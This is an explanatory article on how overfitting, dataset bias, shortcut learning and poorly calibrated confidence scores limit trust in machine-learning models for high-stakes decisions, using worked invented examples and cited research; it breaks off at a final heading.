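# Overfitting and Dataset Bias as Limits on Trusting AI in High-Stakes Decisions

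## What overfitting, dataset bias and confident errors are

Overfitting and dataset bias are two faults that can make a machine-learning system look more reliable than it is. A machine-learning program works out its own rule for a task from examples, instead of following one a programmer wrote. Engineers call the finished rule, including its numerical settings, a model. A model overfits when it fits chance details of the examples it learned from, so it does worse on new cases from the same source. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the examples and the cases people want the model to handle, or between what the examples measure and the quantity people want it to predict. Either fault can make a model give a wrong answer with a high confidence score, which matters when a doctor, judge or recruiter is about to act on it.

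The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained these faults to general readers in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Most of her examples come from the image recognition of the 2010s, but the faults are older than that technology and do not depend on it.

### Learning from labelled examples

The book's first chapter, which Macmillan published as *The Roots of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the perceptron to explain training. The perceptron is a simple learning program that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented in the late 1950s. For example, it can be trained to tell handwritten 8s from other digits. Each picture is a grid of 18 by 18 pixels, which gives 324 numbers from 0 for white to 1 for black. The perceptron multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "8" if the sum reaches a threshold. The starting weights and threshold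 are random, so the answers are useless before training.

Training goes through the pictures one at a time and compares each answer with a label, the correct category, which a person attached beforehand. The procedure changes the weights only when the answer is wrong. It shifts them slightly to move the sum for that picture towards the right answer, with the largest shifts in the weights whose pixels contributed most to the mistake. This is called supervised learning. Deep neural networks, the many-layered descendants of the perceptron, have far more weights but go through the same cycle of answer, comparison and correction. No one tells the program what an 8 is, and training rewards agreement with the labels regardless of how the program reaches it.

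A program that stored every picture with its label would label those pictures perfectly but be useless on a new one. Developers therefore split their examples into a training set, which the model learns from, and a held-out test set, which they use to measure how well it learned.

This arrangement has a weakness, because both sets usually come from the same source. In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, an account of a workshop at the Santa Fe Institute, Mitchell (2020) notes that supervised learning typically takes training and test data from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of cases in the same proportions, and that much of machine learning theory requires this. In hospitals and courts, there is no guarantee that new cases will follow that distribution. When the data a model meets in use differ from the data it learned from, researchers call the difference distribution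 shift. The direct way to check for such problems is external validation, which means testing the finished model on data from places or people not involved in building it.

### A curve through every point

A small invented example shows overfitting in its narrow sense. A drug's effect, in some unit, equals the dose in milligrams, but the meter measuring it randomly reads one unit too high or too low. A technician takes readings at doses of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 milligrams and gets 1, 0, 3, 2 and 5. The straight line that best fits these readings, meaning the one with the smallest total squared error, is effect = dose + 0.2. It misses all five readings, by about one unit on average. A more flexible formula, with terms up to the fourth power of the dose, has five adjustable numbers, which is enough to pass through all five readings and have zero error on the training set.

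For a new dose of 3.5 milligrams, where the true effect is 3.5, the line predicts 3.7 and the curve predicts about 1.9. The curve is further off because it bends to fit two readings that happened to be low and high, respectively. At 5 milligrams, just outside the range of the readings, the line predicts 5.2 and the curve predicts 36.

The curve has fitted the meter's random errors as if they were facts about the drug. A held-out test reveals this because the error jumps from zero on the training set to something large on new readings. That jump is the sign of overfitting. A perfect fit alone doesn't prove it, since some large neural networks fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new cases. More readings also reduce overfitting. With a thousand over the same range of doses, the random errors largely cancel, and even the flexible curve comes close to the true line.

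Suppose instead that the meter always reads two units too high. With a thousand readings, the fitted line will be very close to effect = dose + 2, and with a million it will be closer still. The held-out readings come from the same meter, so they fit the line and the test score is excellent. Someone would need a second meter to discover the error. This is dataset bias, and unlike overfitting, it does not shrink when more data of the same kind is added.

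Popular accounts often use "overfitting" to mean dataset bias as well. SuperSummary's *Artificial Intelligence*, a study guide to Mitchell's book, combines the two when it describes networks that "overfit and latch onto spurious correlations". This loose usage does some harm because it suggests that a bigger dataset would fix both faults, or that a good held-out score would rule them out.

Overfitting and dataset bias can be hard to tell apart, though. Suppose a few of the chairs in a small photograph collection stand on red carpet, and a model learns to use the carpet to recognise chairs. If the carpet is a coincidence of those few pictures, the model has overfitted, and another thousand photographs from the same source will correct the error. But if the source is a furniture catalogue that always uses red carpet, the problem is dataset bias, and more photographs from it will reinforce the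 error.

### Cases, measurements and labels

Dataset bias can enter when someone chooses, or happens upon, the cases to collect. Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* describes a Microsoft image-labelling service that reported sheep in green, treeless landscapes that contained none. The likely reason is that most photographs of sheep show them in fields, and few people label an empty hillside "no sheep". Such a collection misleads even though every label in it may be correct.

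Dataset bias can also enter through measurement, as with a meter that reads two units high. It is less obvious when the measurement method varies with the answer. If a clinic photographs worrying moles with a good camera and harmless ones with a phone, the sharpness of the picture predicts the diagnosis, and a model can score well without using any features of the mole itself.

Bias in the label may be the hardest of these to notice, because everyone treats the label as the truth. A recruiter wants to know who would do a job well, but the files record whom earlier managers hired. A model that learns to predict those hiring decisions well also learns the managers' prejudices. Similarly, a court may want to know who will commit another crime when its records show only who was arrested again. Because the test set uses the same kind of label as the training set, even a high test score doesn't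 show how closely the label matches what the recruiter or court wants to know.

### The blurry background

Mitchell's best-known example is a network that a graduate student trained to sort photographs by whether they contained an animal. *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, a 2019 review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor, recounts that the network seemed to work, but on a closer look the student found that it was classifying pictures with blurry backgrounds as animal pictures. Nature photographers tend to focus on the animal and leave the background blurry, so blur and animals appeared together in the training photographs.

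A spurious correlation is a link like this one between a cue and the answer, which is present in the data but absent or unreliable where people will use the model. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a link, so it works on the usual test but fails when the cue changes. The blur rule would fail on a sharp photograph of a deer in front of a distant wood, and on a portrait of a person taken with a wide-open lens. The network had not overfitted by the narrow definition, because blur would have kept working on new photographs by the same kind of photographer.

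The story appears to come from Mitchell's research group. She supervised Landecker's doctoral dissertation, *Interpretable Machine Learning and Sparse Coding for Computer Vision* (2014), which examined a network that sorted images by whether they contained an animal. In some correctly classified images, the evidence for "animal" came from the animal, but in others it appeared to come from the background.

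The year before, Landecker, Thomure, Mitchell and colleagues described a similar task in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*. They trained a network to tell chairs from dalmatians, using 30 training images and 30 test images of each. It averaged 94% accuracy on the test images over ten random splits. They then traced each answer back through the network. Their method divides the final score among the features that produced it, then divides each feature's share among the parts of the network that fed it, and so on down to single pixels. It colours each pixel by how much it moved the answer towards "chair" or "dalmatian". They had first tested the method on simple artificial shapes for which they knew the right explanation.

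In 5 of 60 test classifications, the answer was correct but the background seemed to have contributed more than the object. The count is small and rests on the researchers' visual impression, not a formal measure. With so few training images, nobody can say how much of the effect came from overfitting and how much from bias in the collection. It does show that a correct answer on a test image may depend little on the object in it. Those five answers still count as successes in the accuracy figure. The researchers therefore asked whether high scores on this widely used image collection showed an ability to recognise objects or only the use of background statistics.

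### Mitchell's wider case

The blur story is part of a longer argument in chapters 6 and 7 of the book, which also covers the problem of rare situations. SuperSummary outlines this problem from chapter 6 under Mitchell's term, the "long tail". Her main example is driving, where there are countless events so rare that each hardly appears in any training set, though a driver will eventually meet some of them. A test set from the same source also contains hardly any of them, so testing on it cannot show how the system will handle them. Medicine has a long tail too, which includes rare diseases and unusual combinations of common ones.

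Models can pick up social bias from their training data in the same way they pick up blur. Mitchell's main example was face recognition, which she pointed out made significantly more errors on people of colour, according to The Christian Science Monitor. If most of the faces in a test are white, the average error rate can completely hide this difference.

She also stressed that people cannot readily see how a deep network reaches its answer. The network computes it through an enormous number of small multiplications, none of which means anything to a reader, and finding out even roughly what influenced the answer takes a special method such as Landecker's. In Chapter 7 she asks under what conditions people can trust such systems with medical diagnoses, loans and sentencing. Part of her answer is that machines lack common sense, the largely unconscious knowledge by which a person knows that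 a blur is not an animal.

Mitchell (2021) wrote in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that networks learn shortcuts, statistical associations that let them give correct answers "sometimes for the wrong reasons", and then make unpredictable errors when the situation differs from the training data. She added that the names of tests make this problem worse. Calling a dataset "reading comprehension" can lead to headlines that computers read better than people, when a program may have passed by exploiting statistical regularities in the questions.

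In 2021, Mitchell described researchers as divided over whether larger networks and more training data would solve the problem or whether something more fundamental was missing. She has continued to work on how to test AI models in papers from 2025 and 2026. Distinguishing overfitting from dataset bias clears up part of that debate. More photographs from the same photographers will not stop a network from associating blur with animals. Adding sharp photographs of animals and blurry ones of empty woods might well do so, but someone would first have to recognize that blur could be a problem.

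### High stakes and high confidence

A decision is high-stakes when a single error can seriously harm someone and is hard to undo. Diagnosis, bail, sentencing, hiring and lending can all qualify. Landecker and colleagues named medical diagnosis and financial decisions as uses in which each classification carries high risk. Good average accuracy is enough for a film website, where a bad suggestion does little harm. But a patient who knows that a diagnostic model is 94% accurate still doesn't know whether her own diagnosis is among the 6% that are wrong.

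Many models attach a confidence score to each answer, an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Users rely on these scores to decide which answers to check. This works to the extent that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. For example, nine in ten answers given at 90% confidence should be correct. Scores can be far from accurate. Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* describes image networks that classified one picture as a starfish and another as a cheetah, each with at least 99.6% confidence, though neither picture showed either animal.

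A hypothetical example shows why confident errors are harder to catch than doubtful ones. A model reads 1,000 scans and gives 900 answers at 95% confidence and 100 at 60%. The doctors have time to recheck 100 scans, so they sensibly choose the doubtful ones. If the model is perfectly calibrated, 40 of those answers are wrong, and the doctors have a chance of finding them. Another 45 errors are among the 900 confident answers, which go unchecked. Suppose the hospital then buys a new scanner that disrupts a shortcut the model relies on, so that only 80% of the confident answers are right. The unchecked answers now contain 180 errors, but the doctors can't tell from the confidence scores, which haven't changed.

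A model's confidence scores can stay high when its answers are wrong because both come from the same calculation. If the model uses blur as evidence for "animal", more blur makes it more confident in that answer. A developer who checks calibration on a held-out set with the same bias will find nothing wrong, because blur also predicts animals in that set.

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow automated advice without checking it against other information. A high confidence score removes one of the usual prompts to check, which is an expression of doubt. A radiologist who tells a colleague "I'm not sure about this one" gets a second opinion. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To do that, a user needs some evidence about the particular case that does not come from the model's own score. Mitchell's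 student got such evidence by examining what the network had responded to in the photographs, but a doctor who has only a diagnosis and the figure 95% cannot do the same.

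## Why a model can pass its test and still have learned the wrong rule

Training a model means adjusting its settings until the average error on the training set is low. A formula called the loss function scores each answer. For yes-or-no questions the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For quantities such as a drug's effect, engineers often square the difference between the prediction and the label. The average over all n training examples is the training error:

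training error = (loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n) ÷ n

The people who will use the model care about its average error on cases it was not trained on. Theorists call this the expected error and define it over all the cases that the same source could produce. Nobody can calculate it exactly, so developers estimate it with a held-out test set. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) defines the generalisation gap as the expected error minus the training error. A model that gets 2% of its training examples and 15% of its test examples wrong has a gap of about 13 percentage points.

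A hospital that supplied none of the data has a further worry, because its patients may differ from those in both sets. Its error is a sum:

error in use = training error + (test error − training error) + (error in use − test error)

The first bracket estimates the generalisation gap. The second is the effect of distribution shift, which a held-out test cannot measure. Most generalisation theory is about the first bracket.

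### Too simple or too flexible

The textbook advice was to keep a model from becoming too flexible, for reasons set out in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018). A model that is too simple underfits, meaning it cannot represent the real pattern and makes many errors on both old and new cases. A model that is too flexible overfits. A graph of test error against flexibility is therefore U-shaped, with the best model at the bottom.

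Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off. "Bias" here means error from a model being too rigid, not biased data. Variance is how much the fitted model would change with a fresh sample. In the drug example, five new readings would shift the straight line a little but could give the fourth-power curve a very different shape. Developers limit variance with regularisation, which discourages complicated fits, for instance by penalising large weights or stopping training early.

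Large neural networks did not fit this account. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) randomly relabeled every training image in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The labels now had no connection with the pictures, so there was no rule to learn. A network with about 1.6 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. It scored 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would give.

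With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but scored 85.75% on the test. Its size, training procedure and training error were the same in both runs, yet the gap between training and test scores was 14 points in this run and 90 in the other, so none of these can explain the difference. Regularisation doesn't explain it either. Adding two common forms raised the test score with true labels to 89.05%, but the network had generalised fairly well without them.

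The experiment also shows that a perfect score on the training set is no evidence that the data contain a rule, let alone that the model has found it. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) adds that networks which perfectly memorise the same random labels agree on the training pictures but differ substantially on new ones. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explores the more hopeful possibility that some inner layers of such a network keep information useful for predicting the true labels, and that the errors come from how the final layers use it.

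### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues studied models that keep growing after they can already fit every training example. In one experiment, they trained a simple network on 10,000 handwritten digits, adjusting only its last layer of weights. As they added weights, the test error first fell and then rose, following the familiar U-shaped curve. It peaked at about 10,000 weights, just enough to fit every example, and at that size the model had no predictive ability. With more weights, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent.

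The fourth-power curve through the five drug readings sits at such a peak. It has as many adjustable numbers as there are readings, so only one such curve passes through them all, even if it swings wildly between the points. A formula with fifty adjustable numbers could pass through the same five readings in endless ways, some of them smooth. The training procedure determines which fit the model learns, and the one Belkin and colleagues used picks the fit with the smallest weights. When they fitted ten points with 40 adjustable weights and then with 4,000, their measure of the weights' size fell from about 695 to 159, and the curve became visibly smoother.

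It is less clear how general double descent is. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) called it a conjecture and noted that researchers may have to try many closely spaced model sizes to see the peak. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) describes it as prevalent across many kinds of model, but cites 2023 work proposing that it may not be inherent to deep learning.

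These results refute the old rule that a model with no training error must be overfitted, but they don't show that overfitting no longer matters. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the labels, test error rose steadily even though training error stayed at zero, so a network that can fit wrong labels still makes more errors on new cases because of them. Not every big network is past the peak, either. Belkin and colleagues estimated that it might take about a billion parameters to exactly fit ImageNet, which has about a million pictures in a thousand categories. Many ImageNet networks of the time were smaller, and the old U-shaped curve was the better guide for them.

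A test can also fail to detect overfitting. *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (Malik, 2020) warns that cross-validation, in which developers split their data several times and use each part in turn as the test set, gives overly optimistic results when the cases depend on one another. If one of a patient's X-rays is in the training data and another is in the test data, a model can get the second right by recognising her ribs, which won't help it with new patients.

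Researchers have not settled why large networks generalise. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) found no satisfactory explanation, and *Memorization in image classification* still treats the question as a central puzzle. Even a full answer would not address dataset bias, because most theorists, including Belkin and colleagues, assume that new cases come from the same source as the training set.

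### Two hospitals and a marker

An invented example shows what can happen without that assumption, even when there is no overfitting. A developer collects 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 from each of two hospitals. At Hospital A, 400 are from patients with pneumonia, and the scanner prints a small marker in the corner of every image. At Hospital B, 100 are from patients with pneumonia, and the scanner prints no marker. At both hospitals, a true sign of the disease is visible in the lungs of 75% of patients with pneumonia (its sensitivity) and absent in 75% of those without (its specificity).

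The rule "marker means pneumonia" is right for the 400 sick patients at A and the 400 healthy ones at B, which makes it 80% accurate. The sign alone is 75% accurate. A model that uses both the marker and the sign can't be more accurate than the marker rule alone.

This follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the odds of disease after a finding by multiplying the odds beforehand by how much more common the finding is in the sick than in the healthy. The odds of pneumonia at A start at 4 to 1. The sign is three times as common in the sick, so seeing it raises the odds to 12 to 1, and not seeing it lowers them to 4 to 3. Pneumonia is more likely than not in both cases. At B, the odds start at 1 to 4 and become 3 to 4 with the sign or 1 to 12 without it, so pneumonia is less likely than not in both cases.

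| Source of X-ray | True sign | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Chance of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, marker | Present | 300 | 25 | 92% |
| A, marker | Absent | 100 | 75 | 57% |
| B, no marker | Present | 75 | 100 | 43% |
| B, no marker | Absent | 25 | 300 | 8% |

If missed cases and false alarms count equally, the best possible classifier for these data always follows the marker, regardless of the sign. It scores 80% on a held-out test with X-rays from A and B, the same as in training, so the generalisation gap is zero.

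Suppose a third hospital buys the model, and only 10% of its patients have pneumonia. If its scanner prints no marker, the model classifies every patient as healthy. It misses every case of pneumonia but is 90% accurate, which is better than on its original test. If the scanner does print the marker, the model classifies every patient as sick and is 10% accurate. The 75% rule based on the sign would have found three-quarters of the patients with pneumonia in either case. But if the scanner printed no marker, anyone comparing accuracy alone would have chosen the model over the rule, because the model's accuracy would be higher.

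More X-rays from A and B would not help, just as extra readings did not correct the meter that read two units high. The training procedure has not malfunctioned either. If a developer forced the model to use only the sign, its score on the usual test would fall by five points. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, in which a model predicts a numerical quantity. Up to a point, relying on a spurious feature lowers the test error when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

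Whether the classifier follows the marker depends on how accurate the true sign is. If the sign's sensitivity and specificity were both above 80%, the best classifier would follow the sign rather than the marker in every case. A model is therefore more likely to learn a false cue when the true sign of disease is faint or noisy. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, list this among the reasons models learn shortcuts, noting that the relevant features are often noisier than the spurious ones.

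### Why training settles on shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known version of the general theory. It starts with all the rules a model could learn and narrows them in three steps. The first keeps the rules that fit the training set. The second keeps those that also work on new examples from the same source, which removes the overfitted rules. The third keeps those that still work when the data change in ways that shouldn't matter. The rules removed in the third step are shortcuts, and an ordinary held-out test cannot distinguish them from the rule the developer intended.

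Researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned position instead of shape. A rule that counted white pixels would also have passed the first test, since the moons were smaller. People expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right answer.

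Geirhos and colleagues write that a network's structure, its training data, its loss function and the procedure that adjusts its weights all influence which rule it learns. For instance, a convolutional network could not have learned the position rule, because it applies the same small filters all over a picture. The usual loss function for classification also does little to make a network keep learning once it has found one simple cue that works.

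*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured how strongly neural networks can favour simple features. It defined a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes as well as that feature allows, so a feature that needs one piece is simpler than one that needs four. In one dataset, each picture had a handwritten digit above a vehicle. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to give the answer. Shuffling the digits among the pictures reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made no difference, which showed that the networks had learned nothing usable about cars and trucks.

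In some of their artificial data, the networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate than the complex ones. This suggests that the two-hospital example understates the problem. In that example, the model relied on the marker because it was more accurate than the sign, but a model might also rely on a less accurate marker because it is easier to learn.

Shah and colleagues built their datasets to make the effect visible, and they conjecture that it occurs more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, give the idea firmer mathematical support, though only for networks with a single layer between input and output. Removing false cues may not solve the problem. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the preference for simplicity can harm one group of people even when the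 data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, if that group's cases are harder for the model to learn.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the two-hospital example, a model scores higher on the test by using the marker than by using the sign, so every well-trained model should end up with the same fault. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure and distinguishes it from underspecification, where a training process can produce many models that do equally well on the held-out test but may behave differently elsewhere. Which one the developer gets depends on chance.

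A standard epidemic model can fit the same early case counts in different ways and predict very different peaks. In this model, early cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is how long that person stays infectious. If the early data show growth of 0.25 a day, a β of 0.5 with a D of 4 days fits them, and so does a β of 0.35 with a D of 10 days. The first pair predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 36%. Because both pairs fit the early data, the forecast depends on where the fitting procedure happened to start. In a simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

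They then looked for the same thing in large networks by training one design repeatedly and changing only the random numbers that training starts from. Fifty image classifiers had almost identical accuracy on the standard test, about 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the classifiers averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Their ranking on the standard test did not predict their ranking on the pixelated one.

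Models also varied in how much they relied on shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues used the same data and design to make 100 versions of a language model that rates how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well on the task, but they relied to very different degrees on stereotypes linking occupations with gender. The correlation between a model's associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

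Their medical evidence supports the same conclusion but is more limited. Ten models for detecting eye disease in diabetics, again differing only in their random start, varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from their training than on the standard test. Two of them had similar calibration on the familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. This shows that the problem can occur in a medical system, but ten models and 287 images from the new camera are too few to give much idea of how large it usually is. A larger experiment with genetic data used 1,000 scores that predict pressure inside the eye. A score's performance on British participants was only weakly related to its performance on others, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

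A model that stops relying on the marker scores lower on the usual test, whereas in an underspecified case a better model may score equally well. Measuring the held-out score more precisely won't identify that better model. D'Amour and colleagues argue that finding it takes stress tests, which check a model under the specific changes it will have to withstand.

### Memorising the exceptions

Overfitting and dataset bias can also occur in the same model. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) showed how a large network can use a false cue for most cases and memorise the cases where the cue fails.

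In the two-hospital data, the marker is wrong for 200 X-rays, those of the 100 healthy patients at A and the 100 sick ones at B. The true sign is wrong for 250. A large enough model can reach zero training error with either cue by memorising the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues hypothesised that training favours the solution with fewer examples to memorise, which here means the marker. They proved a version of this for a simple linear model. Training such a model finds the smallest weights that fit all the data, and every memorised example adds to the weights, so relying on a cue with few exceptions keeps them small. When the cases that fit the false cue outnumbered the exceptions by at least 2,000 to 1, and the cue was much less noisy than the true feature, a sufficiently large model misclassified at least two-thirds of the cases in its worst group.

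They saw the same pattern in photographs of celebrities. The task was to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people in the collection were women. The researchers trained networks of increasing size and recorded each network's error on the group it classified worst. The smallest network got 25.6% of its worst group wrong. The largest ones fitted every training picture, including those of blond men, but got more than 60% of the worst group wrong on new pictures. Average error fell as the networks grew. The second descent in Belkin's curve is also a fall in average error, and it can occur alongside a steep rise in errors for a minority.

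These networks were trained with extra weight on the rare groups. Under ordinary training, models of every size did badly on those groups. The hospital example shows why the extra weight helps only small models. If the sick and healthy patients at each hospital form four equally weighted groups, the marker is right for two and wrong for two, so it is 50% accurate, while the sign is still 75% accurate. A small model that cannot memorise therefore does better with the sign. A large model can memorise the exceptions to either cue and fit all four groups perfectly, so the weighting no longer favours the sign. In the researchers' simulations, larger models no longer did worse on the worst-performing group once the groups were the same size.

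*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) offers a related explanation. Once a network has combined a false cue with memorised exceptions, its training loss is close to zero, so it stops learning before it has picked up the more meaningful pattern. The paper also notes that memorisation can be helpful or even essential with other data.

This combination can also mislead a developer who checks for overfitting. A large model that follows the marker and memorises its exceptions might score 100% on the training set and about 80% on the test. The 20-point gap looks like ordinary overfitting, so the developer collects more X-rays from A and B or switches to a smaller model. Under ordinary training, either step may close the gap while the model still relies on the marker.

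### What makes a correlation spurious

All of this assumes that the marker is the wrong cue, and researchers do not agree on what makes it wrong. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that such a correlation can be useful. The tides vary with the brightness of the night because the phase of the moon affects both. Lighting up the sky would not move the sea, but someone could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness.

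Bell and Wang analysed 65 works on machine learning and found that different researchers usually object to a cue because it is irrelevant to the task, won't hold for new data, would not be used by a person, or does harm when used. All four objections apply to a real pneumonia model that had learned to use a metal token on the X-rays.

The objections do not all apply in the two-hospital example. The model does harm even without a change of hospital, because it labels every patient at B healthy and misses all 100 with pneumonia. But for a company that runs only A and B, the marker will keep working as long as the mix of patients stays the same. Doctors reason similarly, since one who knows that four in five X-rays at A show pneumonia would rightly take that into account.

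Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation spurious if it is irrelevant to the intended task, even if it holds everywhere. In their example of telling waterbirds from landbirds, the water in the background is a spurious cue if the task is to recognise the bird, but a relevant one if the task is to recognise the habitat. This definition is coherent, but someone has to say which features are relevant, and nobody may know for a disease that doctors don't fully understand. Agreement with human judgement is also a doubtful standard in medicine, as Bell and Wang note, because many developers want medical systems that outperform people.

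A buyer can check whether the link will hold in use. Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely say where it has to hold, and that no model can work on every conceivable set of data. That is a fair criticism of the papers, but a hospital can name its own scanners and patients and check whether the marker goes with pneumonia there. The hospital also has to decide how many missed patients it would accept in return for a higher average score, which data alone can't determine.

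## Why wrong answers can come with high confidence

In the two-hospital example, a patient at Hospital A whose X-ray shows both the marker and the true sign has a 92% chance of having pneumonia (odds of 12 to 1). A well-trained model would give that answer a confidence score of about 92%, which would be accurate at Hospital A but can be far too high at another hospital. The way some models are trained also makes them overconfident on cases from the source they learned from.

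### From raw scores to probabilities

For each possible answer, a classifier computes a raw score, which can be any number. Most classifiers then turn the raw scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. If there are K possible answers with raw scores z_1 to z_K, then:

probability of answer k = e^(z_k) ÷ (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Here e is about 2.718. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The classifier picks the answer with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence score. Only the differences between raw scores matter, so adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities add up to 100% whatever the input is. A network that sorts pictures into ten kinds of animal and vehicle must divide 100% among those ten even if the picture shows a house number.

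Training usually minimises the log-loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 60% gives a loss of 0.51, 90% gives 0.11 and 99% gives 0.01, and the loss keeps shrinking without reaching zero as the probability approaches 100%. So even after a network gets every training example right, training can lower the loss by enlarging the weights, which widens the gaps between raw scores. Doubling raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 to 8, 4 and 2, for example, raises the top confidence from 84% to 98%, though the network has learned nothing new about the input. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains that in this situation no finite set of weights minimises the log-loss, so the weights would have to grow without limit to drive it to zero.

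Minimising log-loss would produce a perfectly calibrated model if the training data were unlimited, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) points out. But training sets are finite, and a network that gets every training example right can keep lowering its log-loss on them by raising its confidence towards 100%, even if it will get only 70% of new cases right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this effect in a 110-layer image network. Late in training, the network's log-loss on the test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. It was overfitting in its probabilities but not in its answers, which a developer who tracks only accuracy won't notice.

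### Measuring calibration and repairing it

Guo and colleagues gave the first clear measurement of how badly calibrated modern networks could be. They sorted each network's test answers into 15 bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

calibration error = sum over all bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

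In the earlier example of the hospital with a new scanner, 80% of the 900 answers given at 95% confidence are right. If the 100 answers given at 60% confidence are still right 60% of the time, the calibration error is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 0, or 13.5 percentage points.

Most of the networks the researchers tested had a calibration error of between 4 and 10 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories, the error was 4.85 points for an old five-layer network and 16.53 for a far more accurate 110-layer one, mostly from overconfidence. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, as did those trained with a smaller penalty on large weights, though the researchers did not claim to have proved the cause.

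Their fix, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number T before the softmax. A developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log-loss on held-out labelled cases. If T is 2, the scores 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the top confidence falls from 84% to 63%. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.53 points to 1.26. A more elaborate correction, with about ten thousand adjustable numbers, raised the error to 25.49 because it overfitted the held-out cases.

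A model can have a low calibration error and still be useless. Half the patients in the two-hospital data have pneumonia, so a model that gave every patient a 50% chance of having it would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell which patients were sick.

The 2017 result does not hold for all later networks. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models and found that several of the newest designs were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that still newer models were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time on ImageNet, but its confidence was too low, giving a calibration error of 9.4 points. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 1.6 points. Making networks larger or more accurate therefore does not always make them overconfident, and a buyer cannot tell from a model's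 age whether its confidence will be too high or too low.

### Right on average, wrong for the patient

All these figures come from test cases that resemble the training data. Suppose the two-hospital model is used at a new hospital like the third one in that example, where the scanner prints the marker but only 10% of patients have pneumonia. The odds of pneumonia before looking at the lungs are 1 to 9. Seeing the true sign triples them to 3 to 9, a 25% chance, but the model's confidence score is still 92%.

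Among 1,000 patients there, 300 show the sign, and 75 of those have pneumonia. For the other 700, the model gives a 57% chance of pneumonia when the true figure is about 4%. Its calibration error was zero at A and B but is 58 percentage points there.

A model can also be calibrated for a whole population but not for the groups in it. Across A and B together, 375 of the 500 patients with the sign have pneumonia, so a model that ignores the marker and uses only the sign would be perfectly calibrated if it gave each of them a score of 75%. But the true chance for those patients is 92% at A and 43% at B, so a doctor at B who trusted the score would overestimate their risk. Avoiding the shortcut does not prevent this problem, and checking for it requires measuring calibration separately for each group.

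### Confidence far from the training data

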